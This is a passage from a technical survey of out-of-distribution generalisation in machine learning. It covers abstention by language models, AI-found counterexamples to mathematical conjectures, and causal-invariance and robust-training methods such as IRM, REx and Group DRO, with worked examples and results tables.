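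Kelly and colleagues chose their starting questions in May and June 2026 from ones that at least one of five models had got wrong. As with ImageNet-A, this selection biases the test against those five models and similar ones. Newer models have since caught up quickly, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the last six months.

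### Questions with no answer

In open-set recognition, a classifier should leave an input unlabelled if it belongs to none of the classes seen in training. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is *abstention*, which means declining to answer a question that has no correct answer. The question may leave out a necessary fact ("Anna is 12; how old is her brother?") or assume something false ("When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?").

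Abstention differs from novelty detection because a question can look familiar and still be one a model should not answer. The question about Einstein is made entirely of familiar parts, and many people may have asked something like it. A novelty score could rate it as ordinary because its flaw is factual. An unusual question may also have a good answer.

Ordinary accuracy gives a model no reason to abstain. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and abstaining earns nothing. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains from answering if

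$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Most tests set the penalty for a wrong answer, $c$, to 0, so any guess is worth making. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right, and a penalty of 3 points raises that threshold to 75%. As in open-set recognition, a fair test also has to include answerable questions, or a model could get a perfect score by refusing every question.

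*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of questions with unknown answers, missing information, false premises and similar defects. Among the 20 leading models it tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average. This fits the scoring argument, because such training usually rewards a model for reaching an answer.

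Those models are now out of date. Kelly and colleagues developed their exam from public failures, which included questions with false premises. A total score of 96% to 98% means a model got most of these questions right, unless the exam contains very few of them.

Results are less encouraging for predicting when a model is likely to be wrong, which it must do to abstain well. Nadgir and colleagues asked five of their agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, how confident they were after each task. The agents succeeded on 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Adjusting the threshold would easily correct underconfidence alone. More seriously, none of the agents seemed to do better than random guessing at separating its successes from its failures (an AUROC of about 0.5). If the agents had withheld every answer with a reported confidence below 50%, they would have withheld at least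 a third of their answers, most of them correct.

The agents' confidence tracked the number of error messages they had seen, which was unrelated to whether they succeeded. So they could do the work in unfamiliar disciplines but could not tell which of their results to trust. As with image classifiers, extrapolating and recognising failure were separate abilities.

### Problems that nobody had solved

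When a language model is tested on an open problem in mathematics, the tester knows that the answer can't have been in the training data. A proof or counterexample can also be checked, so a plausible but mistaken argument gets no credit.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs, and some other arrangements have somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows hardly faster than $n$, staying below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$ once $n$ is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

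The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point $(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches volume near each point. If this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone near any point, and the conjecture said that a single polynomial map would then undo it everywhere. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. One can verify such a counterexample by expanding the determinant and checking that two different points land in the same place. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this check is extremely quick and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the example.

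GPT-5.6 Sol later solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Faisal reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude.

Announced solutions to open problems show that models can solve them, but not how often they do. A benchmark score counts failures as well as successes, but a company that tries a model on 1,000 open problems and solves five will announce only the five. When a mathematician worked with the model, it's also hard to tell how much each contributed.

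Success in mathematics also does not predict success elsewhere. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could settle an open conjecture but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that untrained people can solve. The model scored 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning between moves, so much of the discrepancy came from the test setup. Even the higher score is oddly low for a system that does original mathematics.

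### Whether recombining known methods counts

Sceptics can accept all these proofs and still deny that the models extrapolated. A model trained on most published mathematics has been exposed to thousands of techniques and to decades of failed attempts on each famous problem. If a new proof only combines known techniques, every part of it came from the training data. People also chose the problems and stated them precisely. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize organisers now describe an "invention gap" between applying known ideas and creating new ones. They are designing their next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, to test for it.

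The first argument for the opposite view is that success and failure should be judged by the same standard. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the models had seen both "rotate" and "shift", and only the pair shift–shift was new. If failing on that pair counts as a failure to generalise out of distribution, then succeeding on a new combination must count as generalising out of distribution.

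With 1,000 known techniques, there are $10^{30}$ possible sequences of ten. Almost all are useless, and no collection of text contains more than a tiny fraction of them. A model that finds a useful sequence must have learned something about which techniques work together, and that knowledge must hold where it has no examples. Human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from existing methods. If combining familiar steps never counted as extrapolation, no formal proof would count, since each one consists of familiar rules of inference.

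A good reply to the argument from numbers is that a program that tried sequences blindly and checked each one would eventually find a proof without having learned anything. How far a discovery counts as extrapolation therefore depends on how much searching it took. Tao's remark about brute force is important because it suggests that the model, or the person using it, had some idea of where to look.

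The second side is right under the support definition used earlier. A correct proof along a route that no training text follows is a correct output where there were no data, even if its parts are familiar. The sceptics have identified a narrower question, whether a model can produce a technique it has never read about. One could test this by training a model only on texts older than some important method, then giving it a problem that the method was invented to solve. This would be the mathematical version of removing the drawings, and would need equally careful filtering, because later textbooks, lecture notes and reprints describe old problems in the language of the methods that solved them.

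## Causal invariance as a route to generalisation

Some researchers try to use causality to stop models from relying on shortcuts. They argue that the relation between a label and its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the data-generating process change. If so, a model that captures this relation should keep working in new domains.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes how each variable gets its value. Every variable $V_i$ has an equation

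$$V_i=f_i(\mathrm{pa}(V_i),\,U_i),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(V_i)$ stands for its direct causes, or parents, and $U_i$ is random noise. The function and the noise distribution together form the variable's *mechanism*. An *intervention* replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the others alone, for example by fixing a variable at some value.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, use a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two symptoms, $X_3$ and $X_4$:

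$$X_1=U_1+\mu_1,\quad X_2=U_2+\mu_2,\quad Y=X_1+X_2+U_Y,\quad X_3=Y+U_3+\mu_3,\quad X_4=Y+U_4+\mu_4.$$

Each noise term has mean 0 and variance 1, and the constants $\mu_i$ can differ between groups of patients. If $\mu_1$ rises, $X_1$ and $Y$ both rise, but $Y$ is still the sum of its causes plus the same noise. The relation between $Y$ and a symptom such as $X_3$ is less stable, because if $\mu_3$ rises, the same reading of $X_3$ indicates a lower $Y$ than before.

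In general, $P(Y\mid\mathrm{pa}(Y))$ stays the same under any intervention that leaves $Y$'s own mechanism alone, provided that no unmeasured variable influences both $Y$ and its causes.

Now suppose that $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$ are each higher by $t$ in a new group, while $\mu_4$ is unchanged. The table gives the mean squared error in the new group for linear predictors fitted to the old group.

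| Features used | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom $X_4$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The predictor that uses both causes has the same error whatever the shift, as the theory predicts, but the predictor that uses all four features has a lower error until $t$ reaches about 2.4. Adding the stable symptom to the two causes halves their error and keeps it the same under every shift, so an invariant predictor need not be a causal one. The predictor with all four features beats this combination only until $t$ reaches about 1.2.

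*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* gives a more extreme example. A classifier that uses all ten direct causes of the label is wrong 20% of the time in every domain. Another uses a single effect of the label, whose mechanism stays fixed across domains, and is wrong 3% to 5% of the time. A third uses the causes and a feature that shares a hidden influence with the label. Its error is at most 4% in the training domains but 49% in the new domain.

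### Invariant causal prediction

A learner usually has to work without knowing the causal structure. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed *invariant causal prediction*, which looks for the direct causes by comparing several training domains:

1. List every subset of the features.
2. For each subset, fit a linear model of the label and test whether its errors have the same distribution in every domain.
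3. Keep the subsets that pass.
4. Return only the features that all of these subsets have in common.

If the label's mechanism is the same in every domain, the full set of direct causes should pass the test. Any feature that belongs to every passing subset must therefore be a direct cause. The method can miss some direct causes, but apart from statistical errors, it returns only direct causes.

Missing a cause can seriously harm prediction. Suppose the training data come from two groups of patients that differ only in $\mu_1$. All eight subsets that contain $X_1$ pass the test, and $X_1$ is the only feature they share, so the method returns $X_1$. This feature is a cause, but on its own it is the worst predictor in the table. Kostin and colleagues say that in practice the method often returns no features.

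It is also unsuited to photographs, because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature and no single pixel causes the label "cow".

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) in 2019 to apply the same idea to neural networks. Instead of choosing among given features, IRM learns a function $\Phi$ that computes new ones, and a classifier $w$ that turns them into a prediction. If $R_e$ is the expected loss in training domain $e$, the objective is

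$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires that, given the features, the same classifier be the best possible one in every training domain. Features whose relation to the label changes between domains normally violate it.

Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every domain each time $\Phi$ changes. The practical version, IRMv1, lets the network output its prediction directly, multiplies it by a dummy number $w$ fixed at 1, and adds a penalty:

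$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

The gradient measures how quickly the loss in domain $e$ would change if one scaled the predictions up or down. It is zero in every domain only if a small rescaling would not reduce the loss in any of them.

In Colored MNIST, for example, colour matches the label 90% of the time in the first training domain and 80% in the second, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both. A rule that predicts from colour with 85% confidence is underconfident in the first domain and overconfident in the second, so its gradients are −0.087 and +0.087. A rule that predicts from shape with 75% confidence is correctly calibrated in both, so its gradients are zero. ERM selects the colour rule because its average loss is lower, at 0.42 against 0.56. Once the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 19, the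 shape rule has the lower total of loss and penalty.

### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed comparing the losses themselves. The simpler version of their method, V-REx, penalises the variance of the loss across the $m$ training domains:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\{R_1,\dots,R_m\}+\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e.$$

In the same example, the colour rule has losses of 0.336 and 0.509 in the two training domains, and the shape rule has a loss of 0.562 in both. When $\beta$ is above about 37, V-REx favours the shape rule even though its loss is higher in each domain, a trade-off the method is designed to allow.

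The other version, MM-REx, explains the name. It minimises

$$\max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\;\lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\;\sum_{e=1}^{m}\lambda_eR_e,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ can be negative. If it is −1 and there are two domains, the objective is twice the larger loss minus the smaller one. For the colour rule, that is $2\times0.509-0.336=0.683$. This is exactly the loss the rule would have in a domain where colour agrees with the label 70% of the time, which continues the step from 90% to 80%. The shape rule's loss remains 0.562, so it wins. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0, the method reduces to Group DRO, which considers only the worst training domain and would choose colour.

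Setting $\lambda_{\min}$ to −7 extrapolates as far as the test domain, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time. At −9 the agreement would have to be −10%, which is impossible. The method therefore assumes that new domains differ from the training domains in the same direction as the training domains differ from each other, but by a larger amount.

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal losses across domains can be enough to identify causes. Their proof for a linear model requires three domains per feature, each fixing that feature at a different value, so a model with ten features needs 30 domains. If a predictor has the wrong coefficients, its squared error is a quadratic function of the fixed value. A quadratic can take the same value at no more than two points, so the predictor cannot have equal losses in all three domains.

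Equalising losses can hurt performance when some domains are harder than others. If one wildlife camera takes blurred pictures on which no classifier can achieve an error below 20%, while 5% is possible elsewhere, a strong penalty would push the error up to 20% everywhere. IRM handles this case better because one classifier may be the best available for every camera even if its error differs between them. But unlike equalising losses, IRM offers no protection against covariate shift.

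### Results on Colored MNIST

The table gives Krueger and colleagues' results, with accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Training domains | Reversed test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75 | 75 |

IRM and both versions of REx lost about 15 points of training accuracy but gained about 50 points on the reversed domain. They performed almost as well as a model trained without colour, so the objectives can work as intended.

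Choosing the penalty's strength is harder. The REx experiments reused hyperparameters from the original IRM work, and Krueger and colleagues mark some results as tuned on the test domain. When they selected hyperparameters on the training domains, as DomainBed usually does, the benefit vanished, because validation on those domains favours models that use colour. With this selection method, V-REx averaged 52.1% over the three domains of Colored MNIST and 85.8% on PACS, each 0.1 points above ERM.

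Krueger and colleagues also built three harder variants of Colored MNIST, in which the mix of classes, digits or shades differed between the training domains. V-REx did better than IRM on all three. To check that this was not due to poor hyperparameters, they tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. When the imbalance was severe, no IRM setting beat chance. Most REx settings also failed to beat chance, but between 2.0% and 23.7% succeeded, depending on the variant.

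### Too few domains, or too similar

Suppose a cow classifier can use two shortcuts, background and ear tags. At the first ranch, background has a strength of 3 and tags a strength of 1. At the second, background has a strength of 1 and tags a strength of 2. Each shortcut looks unstable by itself because its strength varies, but background plus twice the tags has a strength of 5 at both ranches. If the noise is also the same, comparing the two ranches cannot show that this combination is a shortcut. At a third ranch, where background has a strength of −3 and there are no tags, the combination has a strength of −3 and favours the wrong label.

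In general, a combination of $d_s$ shortcuts must satisfy one equation per training domain to look stable, so with $E$ domains a solution normally exists whenever $E\le d_s$. Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) that IRM needs more than $d_s$ training domains in their linear model. With $d_s$ or fewer, a predictor that uses shortcuts can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower loss than the invariant predictor. A photograph offers many possible shortcuts, but the DomainBed datasets have only three to six domains.

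Their result for non-linear models is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that relies on the invariant features near the training data and behaves like ERM elsewhere. It almost satisfies the IRM objective, because the penalty measures behaviour only on the training data, but it fails once the test data differ enough from the training data.

The training domains also have to vary in the right ways. In the skin cancer model, if the two training groups differ only in $X_1$, the predictor that uses all four features works equally well in both. Kostin and colleagues note that IRM, V-REx and Group DRO then reduce to ordinary training and fail when $X_3$ shifts.

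*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) measures this variety with a number $\gamma$, which describes how much the behaviour of the shortcuts differs between training domains. Suppose $k$ of $d$ dimensions are invariant. Under a linear model with bell-curve noise and sufficiently varied shifts, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}.$$

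Doubling the number of domains halves the amount of data required, and doubling their diversity cuts it to a quarter. If the shortcuts behave identically in every domain, no amount of data is enough. In simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%.

The paper's experiments on real data support the theory less clearly. On its version of Colored MNIST, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% with no diversity to 84% with high diversity, while ERM's rose from 54% to 76%. IRM's lead was therefore about the same in both cases, at 7 and 8 points. According to the theory, invariance can't be learned without diversity, so some of IRM's lead must have another source.

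Even with enough data, finding the invariant features may take too much computation. The paper constructs tasks that an exhaustive search can solve from a reasonable number of examples, but no fast algorithm can solve if a certain search problem is hard. The paper assumes that the problem is hard and does not derive this from the better-known conjectures that motivate the assumption. On small artificial tasks, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

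Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, give another reason why such methods struggle to beat ERM. They distinguish conditions that would guarantee generalisation, which nobody can verify with a few domains, from conditions that any successful model must meet. Any successful model's features must, for example, keep all the information about the causes of the label, and a penalty can destroy some of that information. If cows make up 80% of the animals at one ranch and 20% at another, forcing the features to have the same distribution at both must blur the difference between cows and camels.

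Another of their necessary conditions is that the model be optimal in every training domain. This can't apply to Colored MNIST, where the optimal model in each training domain uses colour. The condition fits tasks in which shortcuts add no predictive information once the causes are known. A developer who doesn't know which kind of task they have can't tell whether a drop in training accuracy is necessary for invariance or a sign that training has harmed the model.

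### Whether causal features generalise better

With photographs, nobody can list the causal features and train on those alone. Tables of personal data make this possible because each column has a meaning. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 such tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted the features with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner:

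- *Causal* features almost certainly influence the label, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue.
- *Arguably causal* features include these and any others that plausibly influence the label, even if the label may also influence them.
- *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the label.

In the diabetes task, the domains are racial groups. The causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can also change how people eat. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The table gives the number of features in five of the tasks.

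| Task | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained a wide range of models, including boosted decision trees, neural networks, IRM and REx. They tried 50 hyperparameter settings per method and selected models using data from the training domains.

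In all 16 tasks, the models that used all the features had the best accuracy both in and out of domain. Models using the arguably causal features were more accurate than those using only the strictly causal ones, up to statistical error, and adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and REx, which Nastl and Hardt could run on the eight tasks with enough training domains, typically did no better than standard models restricted to the causal or arguably causal features. Moving any single feature to another category did not change the conclusions.

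Unsurprisingly, a model that predicts deaths in hospital from five features will be less accurate than one that uses 7,491, whether or not the rest are causal. But the drop in accuracy between domains was also no smaller for causal features, which is more damaging because stability was supposed to be their advantage.

Even that is an imperfect test of the theory, because accuracy can fall while the mechanism stays the same. Suppose a set of causes predicts the label with 95% accuracy for young people and 60% for old people. Accuracy will then be lower in a domain with more old people, even though the causal relation is unchanged.

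Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have refuted the theory, which guarantees that causal features give the lowest worst-case error over arbitrarily large interventions. Real domains may differ only mildly, and in their simulations causal features became the best choice only under strong shifts. Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, and that advocates of causal methods should produce real benchmarks where these methods succeed.

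### The reply about unstable features

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that many of the features chosen as causal were not stable. They examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models, using plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relation to the label changes between domains. Several features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among the least stable, while many non-causal features had a relation to the label that barely changed. If so, a model with all the features would do better because it had more stable features to use.

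Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured variables were interfering. The second possibility is serious because the theory covers the full set of direct causes, and a survey rarely records them all. A third possibility is that a causal feature looks unstable by itself even though the mechanism is intact. In the skin cancer model, for example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ both cause $Y$, but the relation between $Y$ and $X_1$ alone changes whenever $X_2$ shifts.

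Their simulation adds little. It generates the label as

$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}+\text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the "causal" feature and $\mathbf r$ the "non-causal" ones. If $s$ changes from 1 in training to −1 in the test, the model that uses only $x$ wins. But $\mathbf r$ enters the equation for $y$ just as $x$ does. The simulation shows that it pays to drop features whose effect reverses, which nobody disputes, and calls those features non-causal.

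The reply also risks making the original claim untestable. If instability proves that a feature was not causal, then causal features generalise by definition, and a developer can identify them only after seeing the new domain. Nastl and Hardt tested what a developer can do in advance, which is to consult experts. Their result stands as a test of that approach, at least for shifts as mild as those in their data.

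### What a few labelled examples add

Kostin and colleagues prove when causal knowledge helps a developer who has plenty of data from the old domain and a few labelled examples from the new one. This is an easier problem than out-of-domain generalisation. The causal knowledge takes the form of a list of feature sets that might be invariant. Their procedure, for linear regression, has three steps:

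1. Train one predictor per feature set on the old domain, and add one that uses all the features.
2. Train another predictor on half of the new examples alone. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ too much from it. If none is left, use this new predictor.
3. Use the other half to combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, and discard those far from the average. Repeat until nothing changes.

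Step 2 protects against bad causal knowledge. Up to a constant factor, the result is never much worse than learning from the new examples alone.

How much the causal knowledge helps depends on the *margin* $\Delta$, the difference in error on the new domain between the best candidate and its rivals. If there are only two candidates, the better one has low error, and data from the old domain is unlimited, then about $1/\Delta$ new examples are enough to benefit from the better candidate, once a minimum that depends on the number of features has been met. With fewer than some constant times $1/\Delta$ new examples, no algorithm can reliably benefit from it.

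In the skin cancer model, the predictor that leaves out $X_3$ has an error of 0.50 at both $t=3$ and $t=1.5$. The predictor that uses all four features has an error of 1.33 at $t=3$ and 0.58 at $t=1.5$, so the margin between them falls from 0.83 to 0.083. The smaller shift therefore requires about ten times as many examples. Causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large, which agrees with Nastl and Hardt's simulations.

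But large shifts are also the easiest to detect without causal knowledge. Kostin and colleagues ran their procedure on the skin cancer model with four and eight new examples. At large shifts it found the best invariant predictor even when it started from all 16 subsets of the features. Starting from a shorter, causally informed list helped mainly at moderate shifts, and mainly with only four examples.

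Their experiment with gene activity supports the same conclusion. No feature set passed the invariance test, so they used all 512 subsets of nine genes. The experiment tests the selection procedure, but it can't show the value of causal knowledge because it used none.

### Whether generalising requires a causal model

All of these methods start from causal structure and are intended to generalise. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a version of the converse. They consider an agent that observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. A classifier is such an agent, and its decision is the label it assigns. The agent's *regret* is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

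The theorem says that if an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under a large enough set of shifts, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of the environment. For small $\delta$, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$. If $\delta=0$, the decisions determine the exact causal graph and probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. The premises are as follows:

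- The set of shifts includes every *local intervention* on every variable in the environment, and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value, such as fixing it or flipping it.
- The regret bound holds under each of these shifts, including when some of the agent's inputs are hidden.
- The decision does not affect the variables that determine the utility. This is true of labelling a picture but not of steering a car.
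- The best decision depends on how the environment is distributed, so no single choice is always right.

The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes only those whose probabilities happen to cancel out exactly.

The proof reconstructs the model from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a driver chooses between a short road and a long one. The short road is worth 1 if dry and −1 if flooded, and the long road is always worth 0. An observer who can only watch the driver's choices wants to know the probability $p$ that rain floods the short road.

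The observer tells the driver that with probability $q$ somebody will make it rain, and otherwise somebody will keep the road dry. The expected value of the short road is then

$$q(1-2p)+(1-q)=1-2pq.$$

A perfect driver takes the short road as long as this is positive, and switches at $q=1/(2p)$. If the switch comes at $q=0.625$, $p$ must be 0.8. The observer can find the probability of flooding without rain in the same way. If the two probabilities differ, rain affects flooding. Richens and Everitt repeat this for each variable, working backwards from those that affect the utility directly.

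If the driver is imperfect, with a regret of up to 0.1, the switch could come anywhere between $q=0.5625$ and $q=0.6875$, and the observer would infer a $p$ between 0.73 and 0.89.

The theorem shows that the agent's decisions, taken over all the shifts, contain the same information as a causal model. The agent need not store a causal graph or reason with one, since an enormous table of the right decision for every possible intervention would also contain this information. Richens and Everitt also show that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under such shifts, so for these tasks having the model is equivalent to being able to make good decisions.

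### Why a benchmark does not meet the premises

A finite benchmark covers far fewer shifts than the proof requires. With ten binary variables, the proof requires the distribution of each variable for every setting of the other nine, or $10\times2^9=5{,}120$ cases, and a search for a switching point in each. PACS has only four domains, and moving from photographs to sketches changes many things at once, whereas the theorem requires interventions on each variable separately.

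Accuracy also does not bound regret. The regret in a domain depends on the best achievable score there, which is usually unknown, and it can be large in one domain even when average accuracy is good.

The most basic obstacle is that out-of-domain benchmarks normally keep the correct label for each picture the same, so one fixed classifier can be right in every domain. Because it never has to change a decision in response to a shift, there are no switching points from which to reconstruct anything. For example, a classifier that labels every cow correctly in photographs, sketches and cartoons may contain no information about why cows stand in pastures.

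Richens and Everitt expect, but do not prove, that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still requires some causal knowledge. Colored MNIST suggests that this knowledge could be very limited. A model that scores 75% in all three domains has learned to ignore colour, but the test varies only one mechanism, so it gives no evidence about how the model would respond to changes in others.

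## Robust training, model averaging and adaptation at test time

Developers can improve OOD accuracy even when they can't tell which features cause a label. They can change how much each training example counts, preserve features learned in earlier training, use more varied training data, or keep training the model on the inputs it receives in use. Each method depends on its own assumption about the distribution shift.

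### Reweighting known groups

*Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) assumes that the test data will contain the same groups of examples as the training data, in unknown proportions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues studied it in large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). To test it, they built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule based only on the background gets 95% of these pictures right but every picture in the last two groups wrong.

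Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group,

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\hat P_g$ for the training examples in group $g$. This also protects against every mixture of the groups, since the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and can't exceed the largest.

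The algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$, and the weights sum to 1. If $\ell_g$ is the current loss on group $g$, one step for all groups together is

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell_g}}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}\,e^{\eta_q\ell_{g'}}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla\ell_g,$$

where $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Suppose four groups start with a weight of 25% each, three have a loss of 0.1 and the fourth has a loss of 2. With $\eta_q=0.1$, one step raises the fourth group's weight to 29%, and ten steps at the same losses raise it to 69%.

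| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| ERM, strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and size adjustment | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The penalty matters because a large network can memorise all 56 waterbirds on land. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so Group DRO has no high-loss group to upweight. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and most blond people are women, Group DRO without the strong penalty did no better than ERM (41.1% each). A strong penalty prevents memorising, so the network must lose accuracy on some groups, and under ERM those are the rare ones. The size adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, because the network is more likely to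 memorise small groups.

Much of the gain comes from balancing the groups. In a comparison with wider tuning, sampling every group equally often reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO. But on a test of whether two sentences contradict each other, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, while Group DRO did 11 points better than ERM.

Group DRO also requires someone to name the shortcut and label each training example for it, though the labels can be imperfect. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced "male" with "wearing lipstick" on CelebA and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above ERM's 37.8%.

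Group DRO adjusts well to new proportions of familiar groups but much less well to groups missing from training. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, trained it with and without the rarest group. Accuracy on waterbirds on land was 90.6% with that group in training and 61.4% without it. On a version of Colored MNIST, the figures were 73.1% and 3.4%. This weakness may explain why Group DRO had no advantage in DomainBed, where the test domain is always missing from training.

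### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, matched Group DRO on Waterbirds with a much cheaper method:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the data with the shortcut.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common.

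Training a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. A new last layer can only reweight features that the network already computes, so the original network must have learned features that distinguish the birds but relied too heavily on the background.

In a second experiment that supports this more directly, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on data in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% on the same pictures with plain grey backgrounds. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%.

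These networks had first been trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds before training on images with the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed a digit that served as the shortcut, and the bottom half determined the correct label. A new last layer could usually recover the information in the bottom half. It failed when the shortcut was perfectly reliable in training and the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit.

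Networks can also lose information before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted the new classifier to features from every layer, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Last-layer retraining requires that the useful features exist and that the developer has examples that break the shortcut. Waterbirds makes the second condition easy to meet, because its validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. The method corrects only the shortcut that those examples break. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained an ImageNet model's last layer on objects with random backgrounds, the model improved significantly on other unusual backgrounds but only slightly on ImageNet-R, which differs mainly in style.

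### How fine-tuning damages pretrained features

If a pretrained network already has good features, further training can make them worse. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting such a network to a task: *linear probing*, which trains only a new last layer, and full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter.

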